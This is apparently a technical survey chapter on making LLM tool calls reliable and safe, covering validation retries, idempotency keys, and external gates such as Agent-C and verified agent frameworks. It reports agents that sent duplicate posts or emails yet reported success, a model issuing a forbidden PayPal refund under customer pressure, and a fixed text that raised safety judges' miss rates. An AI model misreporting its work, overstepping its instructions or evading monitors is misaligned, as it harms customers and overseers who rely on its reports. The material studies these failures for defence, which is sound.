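Only calls that pass validation reach the executor, so the loop guarantees, in the strict sense, that every executed call satisfied the validator when the application checked it, whichever model wrote it. The loop does not guarantee that any call will pass or how many attempts it will take, which are rates. The same loop can apply safety rules, and Agent-C, a rule-enforcement system described in the next section, has a mode that works by asking the model again.

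### The arithmetic of retries

At 90% first-pass validity, retries look extremely effective. If attempts fail independently, three in a row fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. But some requests are harder than others. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt at a particular request fails. After *k* attempts without feedback, the share of requests that still have no valid call is

$$\mathbb{E}[p^k]\ \ge\ (\mathbb{E}[p])^k$$

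and the two sides are equal only if every request has the same *p*. Suppose instead that 5% of requests fail every time, while the rest fail about 5.3% of the time, so that the average is still 10%. After three attempts, almost all of the 5% remain.

| | All requests equally hard | 5% of requests always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid at the first attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Average attempts per call, with a limit of three | 1.11 | 1.15 |
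| First failures that the second attempt repairs | 90% | 47% |
| Calls still failing after three attempts | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Tasks of 20 calls that complete | 98% | 36% |

The repair rate at the second attempt clearly distinguishes the two cases, while first-pass validity and the average number of attempts, the obvious metrics to monitor, barely differ. Raising the limit from three attempts to ten would not help in the case shown in the right-hand column, because the remaining requests always fail.

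Both patterns appear in Verma's data. The study ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a pipeline that answers questions in three steps (naming the entities involved, collecting facts about them, and answering), with a separate schema for each step. Across all models, 75.7% of 2,896 first attempts were valid, and the loop repaired 679 of the 704 failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for most of the failures. For the other eight models, about 90.5% of first attempts were valid, and the loop repaired 228 of the 229 failures.

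Haiku 4.5 failed on all 475 first attempts because it wrapped its JSON in a code fence (the backticks that mark code in chat messages), which the prompt forbade. On the second attempt 240 passed, and by the fourth 451 had passed. The other 24 (5.1%) exceeded the same length limit on all four attempts. Each of these failures ended a pipeline run, so only 142 of 166 runs finished.

### What the error message changes

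A retry without an error message samples again from the same distribution. Keeping the first valid sample therefore gives the 14/86 split between refunds and look-ups from the earlier example, whereas masking gives 60/40. Adding an error message changes the prompt, and so changes the model's probabilities. How much they improve depends on what the message contains.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 50 small text-adventure games. The model had to write a plan of up to four commands that won the game, and a validator ran the plan from the start. If a command was impossible at that point, such as opening a chest that was already open, the validator returned one of four kinds of message. The model had four calls in all.

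| Content of the error message | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Which command in the plan was not possible | 28% | 16% |
| The same, plus the text of the rejected command, in named fields | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 commands that were possible, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus the possible commands, in named fields | 72% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, and it hardly mattered whether the list was written as prose or as labelled fields. The bare error helped surprisingly little. With it, Qwen won 8 of the 50 games on its first call and only 14 within four calls, whereas four independent attempts at the same rate would have won about half. One likely reason is that in the main tests the model always picked the most probable token, which makes it repeat itself unless something in the prompt leads it to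 change its answer. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight won no extra games with bare errors.

These are small models playing one kind of game, but a refund also has a short list of possible answers. The shop's validator could list the customer's recent orders for the same reason the game's validator listed commands. The list also makes it easier for a wrong answer to pass the check. If the model picks the kettle's order, the call passes the existence test, and only the damage claim stops the refund. Each extra attempt gives a wrong call another chance to get past an imperfect check, which a later section covers.

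An error message can also be accurate but useless. When Haiku 4.5 wrapped its answer in a code fence, Pydantic could not parse it and reported only the parsing failure. In all 24 cases that never succeeded, the text inside the fence was already too long. The model removed the fence, usually by the third attempt, and only then received an error about length. In 23 of the 24 cases, that left it only one of its four attempts to shorten the text.

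The problem was common beyond those cases. Of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, 354 mentioned only a parse error when the underlying content also broke the schema. Verma recommends removing the fence first and reporting whatever errors remain, but did not test this. The study also had no retries without feedback, so its results don't show whether the message helped more than simply trying again. Even a specific message is not always enough, as one answer by gpt-4o-mini failed until its attempts ran out, although every error stated the pattern it had to match.

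Sometimes a call fails validation because the schema's limit is too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly by writing slightly too much, for example 251 to 315 characters in a field capped at 250. Verma rechecked the stored answers against a schema with higher caps, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6% with no new call to the model. A developer who keeps seeing the same error should probably check whether anything downstream needs the limit before paying for more attempts.

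### Retrying with fewer tools

*Try, Check and Retry* uses the results of the check to shorten the list of tools, and sends the model no error message. It addresses the problem that small models choose badly from long lists. When the number of available tools rose from 10 to 50, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, fell from 60% to 43%.

The method uses a keyword search to find the five tools that best match the request. It then builds six groups. One contains all five, and each of the others contains one of the five along with a share of the remaining tools, in case the search missed the right one. The model sees each group separately and writes a call or declines. A validator discards the calls that break their tool's schema. The model then receives the original request again, with only the tools whose calls passed, and writes the final call.

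With 20 tools per request, this raised average accuracy over two benchmarks from 29.5% to 54.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 45.0% to 56.5% for one with 3 billion, and from 63.9% to 68.0% for one with 7 billion. The smallest model scored 57.4% when it saw only the correct tools, so the method recovered most of the accuracy lost to the long list. With the benchmarks' original, shorter lists, the gains were only 2 to 5 points.

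The researchers also removed one stage at a time, using the 3-billion-parameter model on BFCL. The full method scored 64.8%. Without the check it scored 52.2%, slightly less than the 53.5% the model scored by answering once with the whole list, so the additional calls helped only when a validator sorted them.

This method takes up to seven model calls for one tool call, although the first six can run in parallel. The tests covered single calls, not longer tasks. The schema check removes only tools whose arguments the model fills in badly. A tool that looks up an order takes the same order number as `issue_refund`, so it would pass the check in nearly every conversation, and the model would still have to choose between the two.

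### How many attempts, and what comes after them

Most measurements of how much each repair attempt helps come from programming, where compilers and tests act as validators. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six repair workflows with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs each. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain. The simplest workflow was a plain chat that wrote tests for existing code. There, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 267%, the second by 92%, the third and fourth by about 12% each, and no later repair by more than 6%.

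One comparison in that study suggests that many repairs work by giving the model information missing from the first prompt. The researchers ran two versions of the same code-writing tool. When the first prompt included the tests that the code had to pass, the first repair added only 4.6%. When the model learned about the tests only through error messages, the first repair added 871%. Most of that gain came from information the developer could have supplied at the start. The shop can likewise put the customer's orders in the first prompt, and many conversations will then never need a retry.

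Retrying does not solve every problem. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested how well models repair their own code. On 50 programming problems, repair raised the share solved by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B solved one problem from another benchmark on its fourth attempt, after three wrong answers, but failed a different problem five times with the same type of error. Some problems remained unsolved by every model in the study even after four repairs, so switching to another of those models would not have helped.

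A refund call is far simpler than a program, so a limit of three attempts is probably enough. The exact limit matters less than what the application does after the last attempt fails. It must not execute the least bad attempt, because that would give up the guarantee. As a fallback, the shop could show the customer a menu of their orders. The customer picks the lamp, ordinary code looks up the price and the damage claim, and the application issues the refund or passes the case to an employee. This fallback doesn't use a model, so it works the same way whichever model failed.

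He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, show why a strict check needs a route for rejected requests. They placed a deterministic verifier between language models and the controls of systems such as databases. In a pilot with 40 incidents, the verifier let through no unsafe actions, but it also blocked the response to all 19 incidents that needed one. It had discarded 140 of the 284 justifications the models submitted. Their later design returns schema errors to the model for at most two retries. If the evidence remains ambiguous, the system runs read-only queries or escalates to a person. For the shop, the equivalent of a read-only query is checking the delivery record, which is safe to repeat any number of times.

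### What retries cost

Each retry adds a full model call to the customer's wait. If a call takes two seconds, most customers wait two seconds and those who reach the limit of three attempts wait six. The input also grows, because every attempt includes the earlier calls and their errors. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens and 200 tokens for each rejected call and its error, three attempts use 4,000 + 4,200 + 4,400 = 12,600 input tokens. Nearly all of these come from repeating the original prompt, so shortening the error messages saves very little. Longer messages can use fewer tokens overall if they prevent retries. In Ray and Goyal's tests, messages with alternatives in named fields reduced Qwen's total calls from 164 to 130.

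The cost of retrying depends heavily on the model. On one of the two sets of questions in Verma's study, a run of the three-step pipeline took an average of 3.04 attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.96 with Haiku 4.5, under the same schema and limit. A team that switches to a model with a lower price per token could lose much of the saving to retries.

### When the first attempt may have worked

Retrying is harmless if the validator rejects a call before anything happens, but dangerous once the call has reached the payment service. If the service times out, the refund may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded with only the reply lost. A loop that treats the timeout as another error and asks the model again could issue the refund twice and send the customer $80.

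Checking whether a call took effect before retrying it doesn't always prevent duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) records a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish an announcement on LinkedIn. When the publishing tool timed out, the model listed the recent posts and then published again. The first request was still in transit and took effect after 90 seconds, so the announcement appeared twice. The model reported the task as completed. In another test, gpt-5.4-mini sent a duplicate email after a server error and also reported success.

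The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the application attaches to an operation and repeats on every attempt. The payment service records each key it handles, and if a key arrives again, it returns the earlier result without paying again. In a third test from the same study, Opus 5.5 attached a key made from the product's name, version number and platform to a post, and a blind retry after a timeout did no damage.

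The choice of key takes some care. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the action:

$$k=\text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{type of action},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{time window})$$

Every attempt at the same operation should carry the same *k*. If the tool has a free-text `reason` field and the model rewords it on the second attempt, recomputing the hash gives a new key and the shop pays twice. The same happens if the retry falls into the next time window. A customer who is owed two identical refunds within one window, however, would receive only one. The shop can avoid all three problems if its own code creates the key once, from the damage claim number, before the first attempt. The key then also stays the same if the shop falls back to another model between attempts, because it doesn't depend on what a model writes.

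Keys work only if the service at the other end honours them. He and Yu note that a record kept on the caller's side does not prevent duplicates on a remote system. The remote system has to store the key in the same transaction as the change itself, or a crash between the two leaves a payment without a record. They conclude that if the service cannot do this and its reply is lost, the application must never retry automatically. It should mark the operation as unknown until a person or another data source establishes whether it took effect. Without keys, *Verified Tool Calls* allows a retry once a check confirms that the action has not yet succeeded, and accepts a small window in which duplicates remain possible. A shop might accept that risk for a $40 refund. But the LinkedIn case falls in that window, so anyone moving larger sums should probably follow He and Yu's stricter rule.

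Retrying a partly completed action can also repeat the steps that succeeded. Suppose `issue_refund` pays the customer but then fails to send the confirmation email. If the tool reports a single error for the whole action, a retry repeats the payment. The developer can give each step its own key, or split the tool in two so that the model retries only the email.

Checks before execution also have a timing problem, even when nothing fails. If two conversations about the same order run at once, both validators may find an open claim for $40, and both refunds go through. He and Yu describe the same race between two controllers sharing a pool of 10 units, 3 of them in use. Each controller reads 7 as free and reserves 4, which brings the total to 11. He and Yu solve this by repeating the decisive check inside the database transaction that makes the change, so the first reservation succeeds and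 the second aborts and has to start again from the new total. For refunds, the validator's early check is still useful because it produces an error the model can act on, but the check that prevents a double refund belongs inside the transaction.

### Masking the form and checking the values

Masks and retries work well together, because masks can remove errors visible in the text alone and leave the retries for errors that depend on facts. If a mask had required JSON from the first token, Haiku 4.5 could not have opened with a code fence, and its first error message would have been about length. Verma did not test constrained decoding, but notes that grammars can also express character patterns, maximum lengths and lists of permitted values. Violations of these constraints, together with formatting errors, account for nearly all the failures in the study.

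The validator may still handle length limits better than a mask. When a note reaches the 250-character limit, a mask allows only the closing quotation mark, so the note passes but stops mid-sentence. A validator would return an overlong note to the model to shorten.

If the shop's schema lists the customer's own order numbers, the validator still has to check the amount, the damage claim and the payment history. Suppose the model picks the kettle's order, 47790, and the validator rejects it because the return period has ended. The application can delete that number from the schema before asking again. The model then can't repeat the rejected choice, even if it assigns that choice a high probability, which removes one source of correlated failures. It could still choose a different wrong order, so the grammar also has to allow a reply in words. Otherwise, the shop might refund a customer's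 only eligible order even when it's the wrong one.

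## Enforcing safety rules outside the model

The retry loop is designed for a model that corrects a wrong call after reading the error. But a shop also needs a gate between the model and its tools in case the model keeps proposing refunds it shouldn't, perhaps because a customer persuaded it or because it followed instructions hidden in an email (prompt injection).

If the gate blocks every forbidden call, and calls can reach tools only through the gate, then no forbidden call takes effect. Neither condition depends on the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is new, badly trained or entirely under an attacker's control.

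Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells a gate of this kind, reaches the same conclusion in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He argues that people use agents because they can handle cases nobody planned for, and that this flexibility makes it hard to establish what an agent will never do. Prompts and training have to restrain an agent's reasoning without making the agent useless, whereas a limit outside the agent restricts only its actions. Brooker values good prompting for success rates and cost, but considers it insufficient for safety.

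### How much a faulty model can refund

Brooker's example is a rule that a refund may not exceed the original purchase price and that each order may receive only one. Take 1,000 eligible orders that cost $40 on average. If order *i* cost *p<sub>i</sub>* and the gate has allowed a refund of *a<sub>i</sub>* on it (zero if there was none), then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{1000} p_i\ =\ 1000\times 40\ =\ 40{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

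This calculation uses no probabilities, so the bound is the same for every model. An error rate doesn't limit losses in this way. A model that wrongly refunds 1% of these orders costs the shop about $400, but that rate could be far higher after an upgrade or under attack.

In the worst case, refunds would reach the bound, and nearly all of that money could be unjustified. If honest claims on these orders come to $1,200, a faulty model could still pay the other $38,800 to customers whose lamps arrived intact, and the gate would allow every refund. The amount at risk also grows by $2,000 a day as 50 new orders come in.

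If the shop refunds the lamp on Monday and the customer finds a crack in the mug on Tuesday, a limit of one refund per order blocks the $12 refund for the mug. Capping total refunds on an order at its price allows the second refund and still keeps the maximum loss at $40,000. The shop could also require an open damage claim for each refund. With 30 open claims averaging $40, it could lose at most $1,200. But if the model opens the claims itself, the gate relies on a value the model supplied, which a later section discusses.

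Brooker's code sample enforces a weaker rule than the one he describes. It is written in Cedar, a language for access policies, and permits a particular user to use the refund tool when the amount is below $500. It doesn't look up the order's price or count earlier refunds, so a thousand refunds of $499 on one order would all pass. To enforce the full rule, the gate needs the price from the order database and a record of the refunds it has already allowed.

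All the agents that can issue refunds have to share that record. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents sharing a $100,000 budget, one allowed to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If both spend their full limits, they exceed the budget by $5,000 even though each follows its own rules. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A single coordinating program checks each proposal against the whole state and commits it only if every declared rule would still hold, whatever the agents propose. For refunds, the gate has to check the order and record the payment in one indivisible step, like the database transaction in the previous section.

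### Reference monitors and complete mediation

This idea predates tool-calling models by half a century. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or a device. Programs must not be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough to test thoroughly. Shared computers needed such a component because they ran programs that nobody had reason to trust, and a company that rents a model is in much the same position.

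Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list to five principles that Saltzer had drawn from Multics, an early time-sharing system. One principle in the 1975 paper is complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Another is fail-safe defaults, under which the system grants only the access that a rule permits.

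To apply complete mediation, the shop would list every route by which money can leave. Besides `issue_refund`, the assistant might have a tool that grants store credit or a general database tool that can write to the payments table. A single unchecked route would defeat the $40,000 bound. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment whose network settings block all traffic except to the gate, so it can't reach the payment service directly even if it writes and runs its own code. Under fail-safe defaults, if a developer later adds `issue_gift_card` and forgets to write a rule for it, the gate blocks every call to it.

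### Which rules a monitor can enforce

When a gate decides on a call, it has the history and the proposed call, but not the future. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, in a technical sense of the term. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the damage. If *P* is the set of endless runs that obey the rule, and *x<sub>≤n</sub>* is the first *n* actions of run *x*, then

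$$x\notin P\ \Rightarrow\ \text{for some } n,\ \ x_{\le n}\,y\notin P\ \text{ for every continuation } y$$

"No refund before the customer has logged in" fits this definition, because once an early refund is issued, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email" doesn't fit, because the email could still come however long the customer has waited.

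In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also withhold an action and insert it later. It enforces the confirmation rule by keeping the payment in a buffer until the program sends the confirmation, then releasing both. This works only if the action can be delayed. A model usually reads the result of the refund call before it writes the email, so a gate that withheld the refund until the email arrived could leave the gate and the model waiting for each other indefinitely.

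*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules a gate can enforce when it must decide on each call immediately and can't undo the decision. The gate must be sound, so that no sequence of proposed calls leads to a violation, and transparent, so that it never changes or blocks anything in a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that a sound and transparent gate exists for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise when the next call would break it.

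For a rule that is a safety property, the proof constructs a gate that tracks the state of the rule and blocks any call that would lead to a violation. For the other half, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the rule, even though after each call it could still have continued in a way that obeyed it. A transparent gate has to allow every one of those calls, so it allows the whole run and isn't sound.

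| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? | What the gate has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before the customer logs in | Yes | Whether the customer has logged in |
| Total refunds on an order stay within its price | Yes | A running total for each order |
| No messages after the customer withdraws consent | Yes | One marker per customer |
| Every refund eventually gets a confirmation email | No | No amount of memory is enough |
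| No new refund while a confirmation is outstanding | Yes | Whether a confirmation is outstanding |

The rule in the bottom row is a practical substitute for the one above it. It limits the shop to one unconfirmed refund at a time, although it can't make the model send the email.

Ray's theorem assumes that the facts the gate uses are correct and that a blocked call has no effect outside the system. It covers enforcement while the agent runs, which is easier than analysing the rules beforehand. A developer might want a tool that reports whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never fires probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every policy if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so the question is as hard as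 deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A program can answer it if counters only go up and each rule compares a single counter with a fixed number. That restricted language still covers logging in before access, spending caps per recipient and daily quotas. The shop's price limit doesn't fit it directly, because the limit differs from order to order.

### Rules that need a judgement

Some rules depend on a question that ordinary code can't answer, such as whether an email contains personal information. A gate can ask a classifier or a second language model, but then it is only as good as that judge. Ray shows that for a fixed judge and a fixed stream of calls, there is a best possible trade-off between missing forbidden calls and blocking legitimate ones, and no wrapper around the same information can improve on it. Misses also accumulate. If a judge independently misses each forbidden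 call with probability *β*, then over *H* attempts at least one gets through with probability

$$1-(1-\beta)^H$$

A judge that misses 1% of forbidden calls will let at least one of 20 through about 18% of the time.

Calibration can keep a judge's expected miss rate below a target, provided later forbidden calls resemble those in the calibration set. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attack goals and the rest ordinary tasks. At a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. This was unavoidable because the method needs at least 19 forbidden examples to certify 5%, and only half of the 35 attack goals were available for calibration. At a target of 10%, a judge built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1% of the attack goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

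The calibration also fails if an attacker can influence what the judge reads. Ray added one short fixed text to the judges' input without changing the underlying request. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next, so a judge's accuracy on stored examples doesn't determine how well the gate works in use. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate. Without one, attacks succeeded 45 times and the agent completed 25% of its tasks. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, the same gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it.

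These judges are small, and a better one would block fewer legitimate calls. But its miss rate would still be measured on particular inputs, so it would not be a guarantee for others. The refund bound is a guarantee because comparing an amount with a price requires no judgement.

### Proving that the gate does its job

The argument so far depends on the gate's code correctly implementing its policy. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove this for the agentic framework, the software that runs the model's loop and dispatches its calls.

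The framework uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Its code declares the model as a method that returns a value of type `Action`. Since the method has no body to inspect, the checker has to allow for every value of that type on every turn. This treatment, known as a havoc oracle, covers both helpful and hostile models. The type lists the kinds of action the framework accepts and their arguments, so a refund of $9,000 is a possible value, but an action missing from the list is not.

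The proof compares two state machines. The specification briefly describes how the gate should behave, and the implementation describes how the code behaves. In both, the model supplies an action *a* in state *s*, and the machine produces an event *e* and a new state *s′*. An event might be a payment, or "no effect" if the gate refuses. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is true when a step obeys the rule. The specification has its own version of the policy, Π<sub>S</sub>, and so does the implementation, Π<sub>I</sub>.

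The implementation refines the specification if three conditions hold. The right-hand column applies them to the rule of one refund per order.

| Condition | General form | For refunds |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The two machines start in corresponding states | The specification's set of refunded orders is empty, and so is the payments table |
| R2 | From corresponding states, the specification can match any step of the implementation with the same action and a corresponding event, and the new states correspond too | The code pays $40 on order 48213 and adds a row, and the specification adds 48213 to its set |
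| R3 | If the specification's step satisfies Π<sub>S</sub>, the matching step of the implementation satisfies Π<sub>I</sub> | If 48213 was not yet in the set and $40 is within its price, the real payment obeys the rule |

The soundness theorem also requires the specification to satisfy Π<sub>S</sub> for every possible sequence of actions. Every step of the implementation then satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>, whichever model supplies the actions.

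1. Take any model and any run of the implementation with it, and list the model's actions in order.
2. By R1, the two machines start in corresponding states.
3. By R2, the specification can match the opening step using the same action, and the states still correspond afterwards. Repeating this for each later step builds a whole run of the specification from the same list of actions.
4. The specification obeys its policy for every list of actions, so it obeys it for this one.
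5. By R3, each step of the implementation obeys the real policy too.

The model contributes only the list of actions, and the argument holds for any list, including a better one that a more capable model might find.

To apply the result to a running system, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, which means that everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the verified interface and appears as an event in the proof. The theorem therefore assumes complete mediation. This assumption fails if the agent can open its own network connection, which Brooker's network rules would prevent. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands causes a different problem, because the gate can still check that the agent called the shell, but that one permitted action could do almost anything.

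The trusted base excludes the model, its training and its prompts, but includes the policy, the mapping between the two machines, effect exclusivity, Dafny's checker and compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the model's text into an `Action`. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage from bugs in the layers below it.

### What the PocketFlow proof covers

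Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check the proofs for each path through the program. They believe this is the first such proof for an agentic framework.

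The proved policy covers which tools the agent may call, but not the arguments it may pass to them. If `issue_refund` were on the approved list, the policy would allow a $9,000 refund. The general theorem could cover the refund rule, but someone would have to write and prove that policy. The state machine also leaves out concurrency, so the proof would not rule out a double refund from two simultaneous requests. The proof applies to the Dafny description of the program, not to the Python that Dafny generates from it. When Moon and Varshney tested that Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events, which is evidence but not proof that the running program enforces the policy.

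Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of expert time, so Moon and Varshney had Claude models generate the specifications and proofs. The second program they tried was an agent that may read only documents on an approved list, but the template for safety rules had no field for documents. When the model that wrote the specification could see the program's code, it left the nearest field, the list of tool calls, permanently empty. The condition "every tool call in this list is approved" was then true only because the list was empty. The proof still passed Dafny and three further checks designed to catch weak specifications. When the model couldn't see the code, it recorded document reads as tool calls, so the condition applied to them.

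A shop could make the same mistake by proving that no refund in a log exceeds the purchase price when the program never writes refunds to that log. So even after the proof passes, someone has to check that the policy covers the right events.

### Rules about the order of calls

Some safety rules govern the order of tool calls, such as a rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before sending a refund. NOMOS, whose tests are described in a later section, covers such rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which was built to enforce them.

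A developer writes the rules in a small language whose main terms are `Before`, `After`, `Seq` (one call must follow another), `Forall` and `Exists`. Rules can refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to facts from the tools' databases. One of the rules Kamath and colleagues wrote requires identification before an agent looks up an order. In simplified notation and adapted to refunds, it would read roughly like this:

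```
Before( issue_refund(order = o), always,
        look_up_user(email),
        user_found and user = owner(o) )
```

Before the agent refunds order `o`, it must have successfully looked up a user by email, and that user must be the one who placed the order. Checking only that a lookup happened would let one customer log in and refund another customer's order.

Agent-C keeps a trace of all calls, their outputs and the relevant database facts. When the model proposes a call *c* after trace *τ*, Agent-C translates the trace, the call and the rules Ψ into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, the theorem prover that AGDecode also uses. The call goes ahead only if the rules can still be satisfied:

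$$\text{allow } c\ \iff\ \tau\,c\,u \text{ satisfies } \Psi \text{ for some continuation } u$$

Agent-C tests whole calls the way a constrained decoder tests tokens. If the solver fails to find an answer, Agent-C discards the call, which is a fail-safe default.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace obeys the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the trace with that call added also obeys them. The limit described earlier applies to `After` rules. If a rule requires a confirmation after every refund, Agent-C allows the refund because a confirmation could still follow. If the model then ends the conversation without sending one, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error, but the refund has already gone through. The theorem about whole sessions therefore covers only those that end without an error.

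With open models, Agent-C uses constrained decoding to generate the tool name and arguments. If the solver rejects the finished call, Agent-C returns to the start of the tool name and samples again. With closed models, it has to discard the whole reply and prompt again. In both cases, after a fixed number of failures, it records an error that the model can read on its next turn.

The solver checks complete calls in both the constrained and reprompting modes, so they give the same guarantee and differ only in efficiency and success rate. With Qwen3-8B, both modes followed the rules in every task. On retail tasks, the constrained mode completed 42.1% and reprompting completed 36.5%, and the constrained mode wrote about 40% fewer tokens.

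Kamath and colleagues tested five models on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with written policies. Every model followed the formal rules in 100% of tasks with Agent-C, so the table shows how often each model followed them only for runs without it. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completed while following the rules.

| Model | Retail: followed rules without Agent-C | Retail utility, without → with | Airline: followed rules without Agent-C | Airline utility, without → with |
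|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 17.5% → 52.8% | 30.7% | 14.7% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

The Agent-C evaluation also included 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which a simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail cases and GPT-5 in 4%. In one case, Sonnet tried to send a refund to the customer's PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order, although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the harmful requests.

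The theorem predicts the 100% scores, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The scores also depend on the formal rules matching the written policy, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into formal rules. Qwen3-8B got the same scores with these rules as with the hand-written ones, although the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks.

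### What the gate costs in completed tasks

Refusing calls raised utility for every model in the table, partly because a task counts as a failure if the agent broke a rule to finish it. Qwen3-32B broke the rules in 62% of retail tasks without Agent-C, so its utility could not have exceeded 38%. The figures don't show whether Agent-C changed how often customers got what they asked for, regardless of whether the agent broke a rule.

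The rest of the gain probably comes from giving the model another chance. When Agent-C blocks an order lookup because the customer hasn't identified themselves, the model can ask for an email address and continue. Other enforcement systems gave mixed results. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, reached a utility of 37.4%, and DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, reached only 9.6%. On airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%, but its agents followed the rules in only 79% of tasks. Agent-C also raised Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

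Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, found a much larger drop in task success in tests without any model. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls through increasingly strict policies, after making a fifth of the eligible calls unsafe and adding faults such as timeouts. With no enforcement, 36% of tasks succeeded and no unsafe calls were blocked. Checking the schema alone changed neither figure. Limits on arguments and budgets blocked 60% of the unsafe calls but cut task success to 13%. Adding human approval and redaction of secrets raised the share of unsafe calls blocked to 68% and cut task success to 7%.

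Under the two strictest policies, the gate refused only 7% of legitimate calls, too few to explain most of the lost tasks. Those tasks more likely failed because a replayed recording can't respond to a refusal by asking for an email address or trying a smaller refund. A model can do both, though how often it recovers will depend on the model. Because a gate blocks only what its rules describe, the strictest policy also let through nearly a third of the unsafe calls.

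## Do decoding constraints change what the model decides?

A mask could change which call the model chooses, because it acts while the model is choosing, whereas a gate acts afterward. For example, if a customer only asks when a refund will arrive and the decoder accepts nothing but tool names, the assistant has to call a tool, and `issue_refund` is the name that best matches the question.

Some researchers hold that enforcing a format does almost no harm once the developer has asked for it. Others hold that it makes the model reason worse or removes its option to decline. Both groups have supporting measurements, but these come largely from different tasks.

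### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee's *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) traces the dispute to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues found that models performed worse when they had to answer in a specific format. Later in 2024, Will Kurt of .txt, the company behind the Outlines library, objected that the prompts for free and structured answers had not been comparable. Switching to JSON usually adds both an instruction to the prompt and a mask to the decoder, and a test that makes both changes at once can't show which one lowered performance.

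*The Format Tax* (2026), as Lee summarises it, measured the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. Asking lowered models' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing lowered it by about 1.6 more. This is the main evidence that enforcement barely reduces accuracy. But *The Format Tax* warns against extending the result to function calling, where a constraint determines which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them.

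*Inference for Reasoning Models* made the same separation but found the opposite split. It tested three models on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with five runs per condition.

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
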